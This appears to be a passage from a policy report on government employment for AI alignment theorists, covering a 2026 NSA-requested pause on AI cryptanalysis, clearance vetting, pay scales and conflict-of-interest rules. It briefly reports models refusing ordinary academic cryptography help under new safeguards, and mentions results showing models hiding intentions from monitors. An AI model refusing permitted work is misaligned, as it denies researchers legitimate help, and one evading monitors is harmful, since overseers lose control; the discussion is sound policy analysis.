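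A few years later, a secrecy order covered work even closer to alignment theory. Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had applied with Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the method secret, although they were foreigners who had done the work abroad and had already lectured on it. The government withdrew the order within days. The method came from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. AI debate descends from the same theory.

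### The pause in AI cryptography research in 2026

VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the NSA had been in private talks with AI companies since that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked them to pause this work. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Anthropic has been waiting since October, Google nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI has also paused.

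On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods.

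Meanwhile, the NSA was considering broader rules, which it had shown to the companies. People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. The rules would also limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses. Constantin (2026) noted in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that it was still unclear whether these would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

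The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down. In a statement on 8 December, it described its work with AI companies as protection against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

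The legal basis for compulsory clearances is unclear. If a company uses its own model and money to find a weakness, the finding is private information, which officials cannot classify under the Obama administration's order. Export law might help the NSA, because US rules can treat telling a foreign employee something as an export, but those rules largely exempt research that people intend to publish. Cooperation is an easier way to introduce clearances. Once the NSA shares its own classified analysis of a weakness, everyone who sees that analysis needs a clearance, and the company's own discovery becomes hard to discuss separately. The companies could also agree to the NSA's terms, as they seem to have done with the pause.

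The case for control is strong here. An attack on common encryption could expose banks, hospitals and governments at once, and replacing the encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement schedules forward by years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

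In a podcast interview that Geo News quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, agrees that the government is best equipped to set the terms. He also thinks governments can, in practice, largely prevent this kind of mathematics.

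Critics think the delay will be short and the harm great. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models with published weights to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve months, and thinks a pause could gain anything from a few months to two years. During the delay, defenders would not know which systems were about to fail. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs (the theory behind debate), argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

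Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the government's own record on encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. The NSA also secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013. Outside researchers check the agency's mistakes and, occasionally, its dishonesty. A short pause while defenders replace weak systems is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent clearance requirement.

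Foreign researchers could lose the most. A source in the Geo News report said officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then bar them from reading it. AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important research to Americans. Alignment theorists also come from many countries, so a similar rule would shut many of them out of American projects.

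Companies can restrict theorists too, because they control the models. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, bans customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but warns that they may block permitted work in number theory and computational complexity theory. Debate research is largely complexity theory. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which cryptographers also study as simple models of ciphers, so an automatic filter could easily misclassify a question about the conjecture as code-breaking.

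In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs reported that models were already refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography, sometimes with tasks they would have accepted weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers cannot get. He also expects some academics to move to Europe and others to join AI companies and work in secret. These predictions are guesses from a polemic he wrote within days of the events. The refusals matter more, because they restrict theorists without any new law. Theorists can still work with pencil and paper, as Davida could have in 1978, but they will fall behind people who have a model to help them.

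Some people in AI safety want to extend clearances beyond cryptography. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Miyazono, who wants them for any research that makes AI more capable. According to Grubbs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has proposed that the government consider reserving certain dangerous capabilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. These proposals could affect alignment theory even though they don't target it. A theorem that makes training more reliable may also make models more capable, and someone would have to decide whether it counted as alignment or capabilities research.

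### How alignment theory differs from cryptography

Cryptographers ask what a code-breaker with limited computing power can do, and alignment theorists who study debate ask the same about a dishonest debater. In both fields, a design that works on average isn't good enough, because the opponent will look for the worst case. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". If that is also true of debate, a protocol that ten cleared colleagues have examined deserves less trust than one the whole field has attacked for a year.

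The main difference between code-breaking and alignment theory is who benefits from publication. Knowing how to break a cipher lets someone read other people's messages, while knowing how to make honest debaters win lets them train a safer model, and Americans are better off if Chinese developers can do that too. Governments also have a much weaker claim to alignment theory, because no agency has the job of keeping it secret, whereas code-breaking has been a state activity for centuries.

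Some alignment results, like advances in code-breaking, could help an attacker. For example, a proof that a model can hide its intentions from a certain kind of monitor would help anyone trying to defeat that monitor. Alignment methods can also have commercial and military value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into products. Officials who wanted to restrict alignment theory would probably start with results like these, so a government team should agree with its employer in advance on which ones to withhold.

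## Security clearances and who can get one

A theorist needs a security clearance to read classified information. An employer has to request it for a particular job, so theorists can't apply on their own. In the United States, the process takes months and is closed to nearly all foreigners, but many government alignment jobs don't require a clearance.

### How Americans get a clearance

Under US federal regulations for contractors (eCFR), a company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only if a contract requires them to see classified information. It may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. The company also needs its own approval, which an agency or another cleared company has to request. An alignment non-profit therefore couldn't get five theorists cleared before an emergency. One of them could become a consultant to a cleared company, but would normally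 have to read classified material on that company's premises.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators then check the answers by looking at credit and government records and interviewing the applicant, friends, neighbours, supervisors and colleagues, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*. Some agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination.

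Next, trained officials decide the case, which is called adjudication. They apply the thirteen guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Officials are supposed to consider the applicant's whole life, including how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to happen again. One serious problem can still justify refusal, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Refusing to answer questions truthfully normally ends the process, so lying about a minor matter is usually riskier than admitting it.

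To see classified information, a person with a clearance must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the specific information for their work. A cleared theorist therefore could not browse secret test results out of curiosity.

Investigators used to repeat the check every few years. The government has mostly replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers search records for new problems, such as an arrest, and alert security staff. Alerts can take a long time to resolve. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported complaints from companies that an open alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project.

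### How long it takes

Official waiting times differ because agencies measure different groups and parts of the process. The government-wide figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The contractor figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, and ClearanceJobs reported them in September 2026.

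| Measure | Secret level | Top Secret level | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, all of government, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | The fastest 90% |
| Whole process, contractors, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days | All |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days | Those that agencies reported, including some jobs without classified access |

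The government's targets for the whole process are 40 and 75 days. Contractors seem to wait much longer than average, partly because their figures include the slowest cases and partly because, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), the government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits.

Theorists with foreign relatives or long periods abroad are likely to be among the slower cases. For April–June 2026, the council calculated that Top Secret investigations took an average of 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must have averaged roughly 217 days for the investigation alone.

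Official data on clearance processing times have been unreliable. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, called for action on significant problems with the data. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that GAO found 36 of 42 sampled timing statistics inaccurate, although agencies told GAO they had corrected the method for data from late 2024 onwards.

AI may shorten the wait. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA was using AI to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person. But contractors seeking a Top Secret clearance now wait longer for adjudication (126 days) than for the investigation (97 days). The government already automates adjudication for simpler cases, though this probably won't help an applicant with co-authors in four countries.

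Many people can start work before the final decision. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share at about 80%, based on incomplete reports from agencies. A civilian agency could use a preliminary decision to hire a theorist within weeks and assign them unclassified problems in the meantime. Intelligence agencies are stricter. They make a conditional offer, then take nine to twelve months on average to complete their checks before making a final offer. The council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting.

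### Non-citizens

People who are not US citizens cannot get a US clearance, even if they are permanent residents. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the rule to Executive Order 12968, which Bill Clinton signed in 1995. The one exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which officials may grant to a foreigner with rare skills urgently needed for a specific contract, if no suitable American is readily available.

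An outstanding theorist might meet that test, but the authorization allows very little. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it covers one project, expires with that project and goes no higher than Secret, even though the applicant needs the type of investigation used for Top Secret. It excludes intelligence information, nuclear secrets and anything the US government has not approved for release to the applicant's country. A British theorist might therefore get limited access to a military model's test results, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not. The NSA's proposed clearance rule for cryptography research would be subject to the same limits.

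Citizenship also matters for government jobs that involve no secrets. In 1976, Gerald Ford signed an order that limited the competitive civil service, which includes most ordinary federal jobs, to US citizens and nationals (*Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment*, Federal Register, 1976). Agencies can make exceptions in specific cases and can fill some jobs outside the competitive service. Still, a Canadian theorist could be ineligible for an American government job even if all the work was public.

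### Foreign ties, drug use and outside activities

Concerns about foreign influence can make it harder for American citizens to get a clearance. Officials consider whether a foreign government could pressure or manipulate the applicant through foreign relatives, friends or professional associates. They take the country into account and can disregard casual, infrequent contact, so occasionally exchanging comments with a stranger in London should cause no difficulty. An applicant would face many more questions about a close collaborator in Beijing.

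Applicants must disclose on Standard Form 86 any close or continuing contact with foreign nationals to whom they have ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation. A theorist might struggle to do this accurately, since some Alignment Forum users post under pseudonyms and the theorist may not know a regular critic's nationality. People with clearances must also report continuing foreign contacts and foreign travel. These duties add paperwork to the international collaboration that this small field depends on, though they don't forbid public discussion.

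Housemates of any citizenship can also matter if living with them creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure. Some alignment researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live in large shared houses, so assessing this risk for them could take some time.

Under the guideline on foreign preference, an American with a second citizenship can get a clearance, and using the rights that come with it, such as voting abroad, is not disqualifying in itself. Problems arise if the person hides it, acts against US interests or works for a foreign government without permission. Applying for another citizenship or using a foreign passport to enter or leave the United States can also raise a concern.

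US law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and agencies cannot waive the ban. Someone who intends to keep using drugs should also expect a refusal. Cannabis use that is legal in California can still be unlawful under federal law, and taking a friend's prescription stimulant to finish a paper counts as misuse. Past use is less serious if it was long ago or rare, or if the applicant has clearly stopped and signs a promise not to resume. In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational cannabis use should not decide a case by itself.

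The guideline on outside activities gets less attention, but it directly affects public discussion. Paid or voluntary service with an organisation that discusses or publishes material on defence, intelligence or "protected technology" can raise a concern. Posting a theorem on a website probably isn't service, but moderating a forum or advising an alignment non-profit might be. The employer's security office can review such a role and find no conflict, so a theorist who has one should ask the office before accepting the job.

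### British vetting

Britain starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a check of identity, right to work, job history and criminal record. It comes before national security vetting, which, as *United Kingdom Security Vetting* explains, has five main levels. Three of them matter here:

- The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people whose work brings them close to possible terrorist targets, or gives them access to information useful to terrorists.
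- Security Check (SC) is for people who regularly handle material marked Secret.
- Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who regularly handle Top Secret material. The Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* describes detailed questionnaires, credit checks, interviews with referees and a long interview with the applicant.

Britain does not generally require citizenship for a clearance, though departments reserve some posts for citizens. Residence is the more common obstacle, because officials need records they can check. According to AISI's *Careers*, the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. A theorist who moved to London in 2026 would usually have to wait until 2028 for SC and 2036 for DV.

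### What UK AISI and CAISI require

Most of these obstacles do not apply to many posts at UK AISI. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas, and not every role requires national security vetting. Non-technical jobs usually require Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025) advertised for someone to manage a group on the Alignment Team that included complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists. The job required BPSS and a criminal record check. The institute had a "strong preference" for people eligible for CTC, and said its advertisements would specify any higher clearance a role needed. A newcomer to Britain could apply, but might lose out to an equally good candidate who had lived there for two years.

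CAISI's general recruitment criteria do not include a clearance, but requirements can vary between posts, and the June 2026 executive order on classified testing gives CAISI a reason to want more cleared staff. The government can also label a job "sensitive" if its holder could seriously harm national security, even without access to secrets. Applicants for these jobs have to meet the same thirteen guidelines as applicants for a clearance. A theorist considering CAISI should ask about the job's sensitivity and its citizenship rules before worrying about Top Secret clearances.

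### Where AI researchers come from

The best-known figures on nationality come from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (May 2025) cites MacroPolo's finding that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers, roughly the best 20%, came from China. The article warns that background checks can take months or years, and that a secret national AI project might be unable to complete them for a large share of the people it wanted.

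That figure overstates the problem for an American project, because it is a worldwide count and many of these researchers work in China. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo found that 38% came from China and 37% from the United States. It defined origin by where people took their first degree, and some who took theirs in China are now US citizens. They can apply for a clearance, though relatives in China might slow their cases.

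MacroPolo did not count alignment researchers separately, and its shares may not hold for them. The alignment organisations described so far are mostly in California and London and discuss their work publicly in English, so theorists trained in China are probably a smaller share of the field than of AI as a whole. But the field is still international, and some of its theorists, such as Marcus Hutter and Vanessa Kosoy, could not simply move to Washington and apply for a clearance. Hutter, whose mathematical model of an ideal agent underlies much of agent foundations, is German and has spent most of his career in Switzerland, Australia and Britain. Kosoy, who founded a research programme on the learning theory of agents, has worked from Israel.

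A rough calculation with invented fractions shows how much these restrictions might matter. If 300 people do direct alignment work, half are US citizens and four fifths of those citizens could pass vetting, there are 120 candidates. A team of ten would then need one in twelve to accept, compared with one in thirty without the restrictions. If only 40 theorists in the world could do the work, the same fractions would leave 16 candidates for ten jobs.

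Not everyone on a secure project would need the strictest vetting. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the highest security level needs to apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models, since most research does not require access to a model's full weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Theorists need the weights even less than most researchers do. A project could employ a foreign theorist without a clearance to work on proofs in an open building, while cleared colleagues test the results on a secret model. The theorist would miss some of what the tests revealed.

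Exclusion also affects where people work next. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026), by a former White House research-security official, describes the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Qian worked on secret American weapons research during the Second World War while still a Chinese citizen. The US Army withdrew his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communism. The government detained and later deported him, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Few alignment theorists could do comparable damage by moving abroad. The bigger risk is that excluded theorists would join a company or leave the field.

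### Exceptions for people a government badly wants

Governments can move fast when they think someone is indispensable. In July 1943, army security officers were still holding up Robert Oppenheimer's clearance because of his links to communists, although he was already running the Los Alamos laboratory. General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, ordered them to issue it at once because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential". Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist, had to become a British citizen before Britain could send him to Los Alamos, and the government naturalised him in about a week.

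Similar powers exist today. US officials can approve applicants who fail the normal standards if the benefit clearly outweighs the security concern, or make approval conditional on extra monitoring. Citizens with no known problems can get temporary access for up to a year while their investigation continues. In January 2025 Donald Trump gave some White House staff Top Secret access for up to six months before their vetting was complete. A president could also relax the citizenship rule for clearances, because it comes from an executive order. A separate law allows up to five foreigners a year to naturalise early if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence.

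Clearances can therefore be sped up or waived for a few famous people, but this is harder for a team of ten. Groves knew whom he needed and had the authority to overrule his security staff. A civilian manager who wants to hire an unknown 26-year-old with one brilliant forum post has much less influence, and may not be able to explain to an adjudicator why that person is irreplaceable.

Exceptions can also let in spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist, became a British citizen in 1942 and joined the bomb project after British security officers repeatedly cleared him. He gave the Soviet Union detailed designs of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, did the same, so a citizenship rule would not have stopped the leaks.

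An exception can also be withdrawn. In 1954, after Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance, citing many of the same associations that Groves had disregarded. A theorist who depends on a waiver may hesitate to tell the government that an AI system it favours is unsafe.

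## Government pay and conflict-of-interest rules

A theorist who passes vetting, or doesn't need it, still has to decide whether to accept the salary. Most American federal salaries are capped at $197,200 in 2026, and UK AISI's technical salaries go up to £145,000. AI companies pay much more, but many theorists work for universities or nonprofits, where pay is closer to the government's and sometimes lower. Rules on shareholdings are a separate problem, mainly for people leaving AI companies.

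### The American ceiling

The General Schedule sets pay for most office workers in the US government. It has 15 grades with ten steps each, and every step has a national base salary plus a local supplement. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs federal personnel policy. In *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, its director, Scott Kupor (2025), announced a 1% rise in base pay for 2026 and no change in the local supplements.

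Base pay in grade 15, the highest, runs from $126,384 to $164,301, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*. The Washington supplement of 33.94% would bring the top step to about $220,000, but the law caps these salaries at $197,200, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior political officials. A Washington employee reaches the cap at the sixth step, so the remaining four steps bring no raise.

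NIST, which houses CAISI, uses five broad pay bands instead of the 15 General Schedule grades. Managers can set a scientist's pay more freely within a band, but the maximum is the same. In Washington in 2026, NIST pays $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V.

NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) advertised a CAISI post across both bands. Both required a record of peer-reviewed papers, and band V also required applicants to have designed and led AI evaluation research from start to finish. NIST wrote these criteria for someone who tests models. Under the same criteria, a complexity theorist who had never tested a model could end up in the lower band, and someone known mainly for forum posts might not qualify for either.

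### Ways around the ceiling

OPM can set special rates for occupations or places where agencies struggle to hire, but these are also capped at $197,200. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system and $209,600 otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists suggested using these posts and retention bonuses to staff its proposed CAISI+. Agencies can also pay recruitment bonuses of up to 25% of salary for each year a new employee promises to stay, for up to four years. Total pay in 2026 normally can't exceed $253,100, and the government defers any excess to a later year.

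Senior scientific staff, and anyone else with a basic salary of at least $197,220 ($20 above the General Schedule ceiling), may not lobby their former agency on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave. A theorist who moved from a senior post at CAISI to an alignment nonprofit could still publish during that year, but couldn't press CAISI to adopt the nonprofit's methods.

The most generous exception is critical position pay, for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise. OPM loosened the rules in August 2026. An agency can now ask to pay up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and OPM's director can approve higher pay, which previously required the president's approval. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, Kupor (2026) encouraged agencies to use critical position pay and gave "advanced research leaders" as an example of suitable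 staff.

The law allows 800 critical-pay posts across the government. The president has reserved 400 of them, at up to $400,000 each, for investment programmes related to national security, which would not cover a theory team. Many posts remain available because agencies have rarely used the power. They had permission for 65 posts in 2025 but paid only 25 people this way, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). An agency has to show that a candidate is exceptional and that its other hiring tools have failed or would fail, and it has to find the money. CAISI, which the government recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Paying ten theorists $400,000 each would use 40% of that.

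Critical pay is also insecure. OPM reviews each post every year, and an employee who has been warned that the pay is temporary can't appeal if the agency cuts it.

Fixed-term schemes are easier to join. The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one or two years. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, which is little more than the ordinary scale. The scheme is mainly for people early in their careers, and the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* describes its work as largely modernising government computer systems. Theoretical alignment research would fit the scheme less easily than model evaluation, which the institute thinks would fit well.

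Being lent to the government by a university would suit a senior theorist better than direct federal employment. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow an academic for up to two years and extend the loan for two more. The academic keeps tenure and can stay on the university's payroll, with the agency reimbursing some or all of the cost, so the federal pay ceiling doesn't limit the salary. Some nonprofits can lend staff in the same way.

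NIST can also hire a professor as a consultant at up to about $630 a day on its standard scale, or about $33,000 a year for one day a week. It also pays universities to employ researchers who work with its staff. One such job, Assistant Research Scientist, offered $60,000 to $120,000, which might attract a recent graduate but not an established theorist.

### UK AISI's separate scale

British departments usually pay technical staff under the Digital, Data and Technology framework. It classifies jobs such as software developer and data scientist by role and skill, and departments can add an allowance to the normal salary for the grade. UK AISI has permission to pay its researchers on a higher scale outside this framework.

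AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a notice with a deadline of March 2026, lists five levels:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
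| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At level 7, UK AISI's top level, the allowance is larger than the base salary. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. UK AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, which is £19,923 a year at level 7. The same percentage of base salary and allowance combined would be about £42,000.

Pay for levels 5 to 7 is the same as the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered in May 2025 for the manager of its alignment theorists, so these rates lost value to inflation over the following ten months. A theorist may also have to wait for a vacancy, since AISI listed no open technical roles in November 2026.

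### What a senior theorist could earn

The table shows pay for a theorist with fifteen years of experience, assuming they could get the top salary at each public employer. It leaves out US pension contributions because they vary between employers. University pay also varies a lot, so the university figure is an assumption. American professors often receive a salary for nine months and use grants to pay themselves for part of the summer.

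| Employer | Base pay | Total pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, top of band V | $197,200 | $246,500 with the largest yearly recruitment bonus | NIST pay chart; federal bonus limit |
| CAISI, critical position pay | $253,100 | $253,100 | Kupor |
| UK AISI, level 7 | £68,770 | £145,000 with the allowance, or £164,923 with the pension contribution | AI Security Institute |
| American university | $200,000 | About $244,000 with two months of summer pay | Assumption |
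| Alignment Research Center | Up to about $400,000 | The same, since nonprofits have no shares to offer | Its 2023 hiring notice |
| Anthropic | More than $300,000 | Base pay plus shares | Its 2025 job notices |

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £145,000 is about $188,500, close to CAISI's ceiling. ARC could pay twice as much as either. But its range began at about $150,000, so a less experienced theorist might earn no more there than at CAISI.

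Total pay at Anthropic is hard to state because it includes shares. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion after the company listed on the stock market in November, an average of nearly $44 million each. The typical employee must have far less, because early employees, who received shares when they were cheap, raise the average. A theorist who joined now would get a much smaller grant.

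The value of these shares also changes quickly. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), they opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, when insiders still could not sell billions of them. But even a modest grant could easily be worth more than the difference between two government pay bands.

### Shares and former employers

A federal criminal law, section 208 of title 18, forbids officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. It also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, or any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. A CAISI researcher with a large stake in Anthropic therefore couldn't help decide whether an Anthropic model had passed a safety test. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, traditionally up to $15,000 in a matter that involves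 a specific company.

Officials who own shares in a company affected by their work can usually either sell the shares or stay out of the matter, which is called recusal. The agency can require a sale if recusal would prevent an official from doing a central part of the job. At CAISI, recusal from one company's affairs could exclude a researcher from much of the testing.

These rules restrict theorists less than people who test models. Proving a general theorem about debate doesn't involve a decision about a particular company, so a shareholder could normally work on it. A conflict of interest would arise if the shareholder applied the theorem to Claude or advised officials on whether to trust Claude. CAISI researchers must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, so ethics officials can raise the issue early.

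Selling shares to meet conflict-of-interest rules costs less than people may expect. Suppose a theorist leaves Anthropic with $5 million in shares that they bought for almost nothing. An ordinary sale could bring a federal tax bill of about $1.2 million. If ethics officials require the sale, the theorist can apply for a certificate of divestiture before selling. This postpones the tax as long as the proceeds go into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. After the sale, the theorist no longer gains or loses from changes in the share price. Anthropic's shares can be sold on a public market now that the company is listed, but employees whose shares are still locked up would have to recuse themselves until they can sell.

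Unvested shares, which an employee receives only by staying long enough, are usually the bigger loss. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Government rules did not cause this loss, and anyone who quits early for a university or nonprofit faces it too.

A company could let an employee keep the shares, but federal law bars outsiders from paying an official for government work. If the company learns of the government job and then decides to make an unusual leaving payment of more than $10,000, that payment can also exclude the official from matters involving the company for two years. Even without such a payment, officials normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year unless the agency authorises them to take part.

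The Tech Force expects people on leave from its partner companies to take no salary from them but keep their unvested share packages. The partners OPM announced include OpenAI but not Anthropic. The companies decide case by case whether vesting must pause, and government ethics offices may judge each conflict for themselves. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this uncertainty could deter senior managers most, because they have the most money at stake.

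Britain relies more on managers' judgement. Civil servants must declare relevant interests and follow instructions to sell or manage them, and they can't take part in decisions from which they would profit. Some also need permission to take a new job after they leave, and the government can impose conditions such as a waiting period. A theorist who plans to spend two years at UK AISI and then join an AI company should ask about these rules before starting.

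### How much pay decides

A government post may well pay a young academic more than a university job. UK AISI's lowest level pays £65,000, considerably more than most British postdoctoral researchers earn, and band IV at NIST starts well above typical American postdoctoral pay. Most British professors also earn less than £145,000. Few of the complexity theorists UK AISI hopes to recruit would refuse a post because of the pay.

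Senior academics might care more about job security than pay. The CAISI post was a temporary appointment that NIST could extend for up to four years. New staff could also face a one-year trial, after which they would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. The government removed one CAISI director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April 2026. A tenured professor who gave up their post would take these risks for roughly the same salary. Joining the government on loan from the university would remove most of the risk.

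Nonprofits are a more serious rival for established alignment theorists. ARC offers similar work without a federal pay ceiling, and Resolution plans to hire many more people. Some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are also likely to fund alignment research. If they gave away 1% of their reported holdings, that would be $2.3 billion, or 232 times CAISI's annual budget. The nonprofits could then raise salaries much faster than any government.

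The same wealth could also help governments recruit. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to work for $197,200, and on the day of the listing The Information's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether many employees would leave. For these people, the rules on shares would matter more than the salary. The salary would matter more to theorists at universities and nonprofits, who mostly own no such shares.

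A well-funded government could close most of the salary gap cheaply. Raising ten theorists from the federal ceiling to $400,000 each would cost about $2 million a year, which is a fifth of CAISI's present budget but at most 3% of the budget proposed for CAISI+. OPM would have to approve the salaries. Higher pay would help less with limits on publication. ABC News reported that by August 2026 CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. A theorist who wants outsiders to check a proof may turn down such an employer at any salary.

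## Alignment researchers who have worked in government

Few alignment researchers have worked for a government, and most of the direct evidence comes from UK AISI's team of theorists in London. They published regularly and discussed unfinished proofs with strangers. In 2026 several of them, including their leader, left to start a nonprofit. The American cases involve less theory. The US government hired a well-known theorist to test models, and CAISI lost one director after four days and another after three months.

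### Irving's move from Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving led a safety team at Google DeepMind before he started work at UK AISI in April 2024. He later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety research, including its conceptual and theoretical parts, was progressing too slowly compared with AI. He wanted governments to understand the risks and help companies coordinate on safer choices, and he thought very few senior technical people were working on that. He had also been uneasy about doing safety research at a company, because it can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice.

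Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI* (2026) as he prepared to leave the institute. He recalled that when he joined, he expected to put technical research aside and advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the safety research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. Two years later he called this "a bad take", because companies had settled on a narrow set of approaches and left many others to independent researchers.

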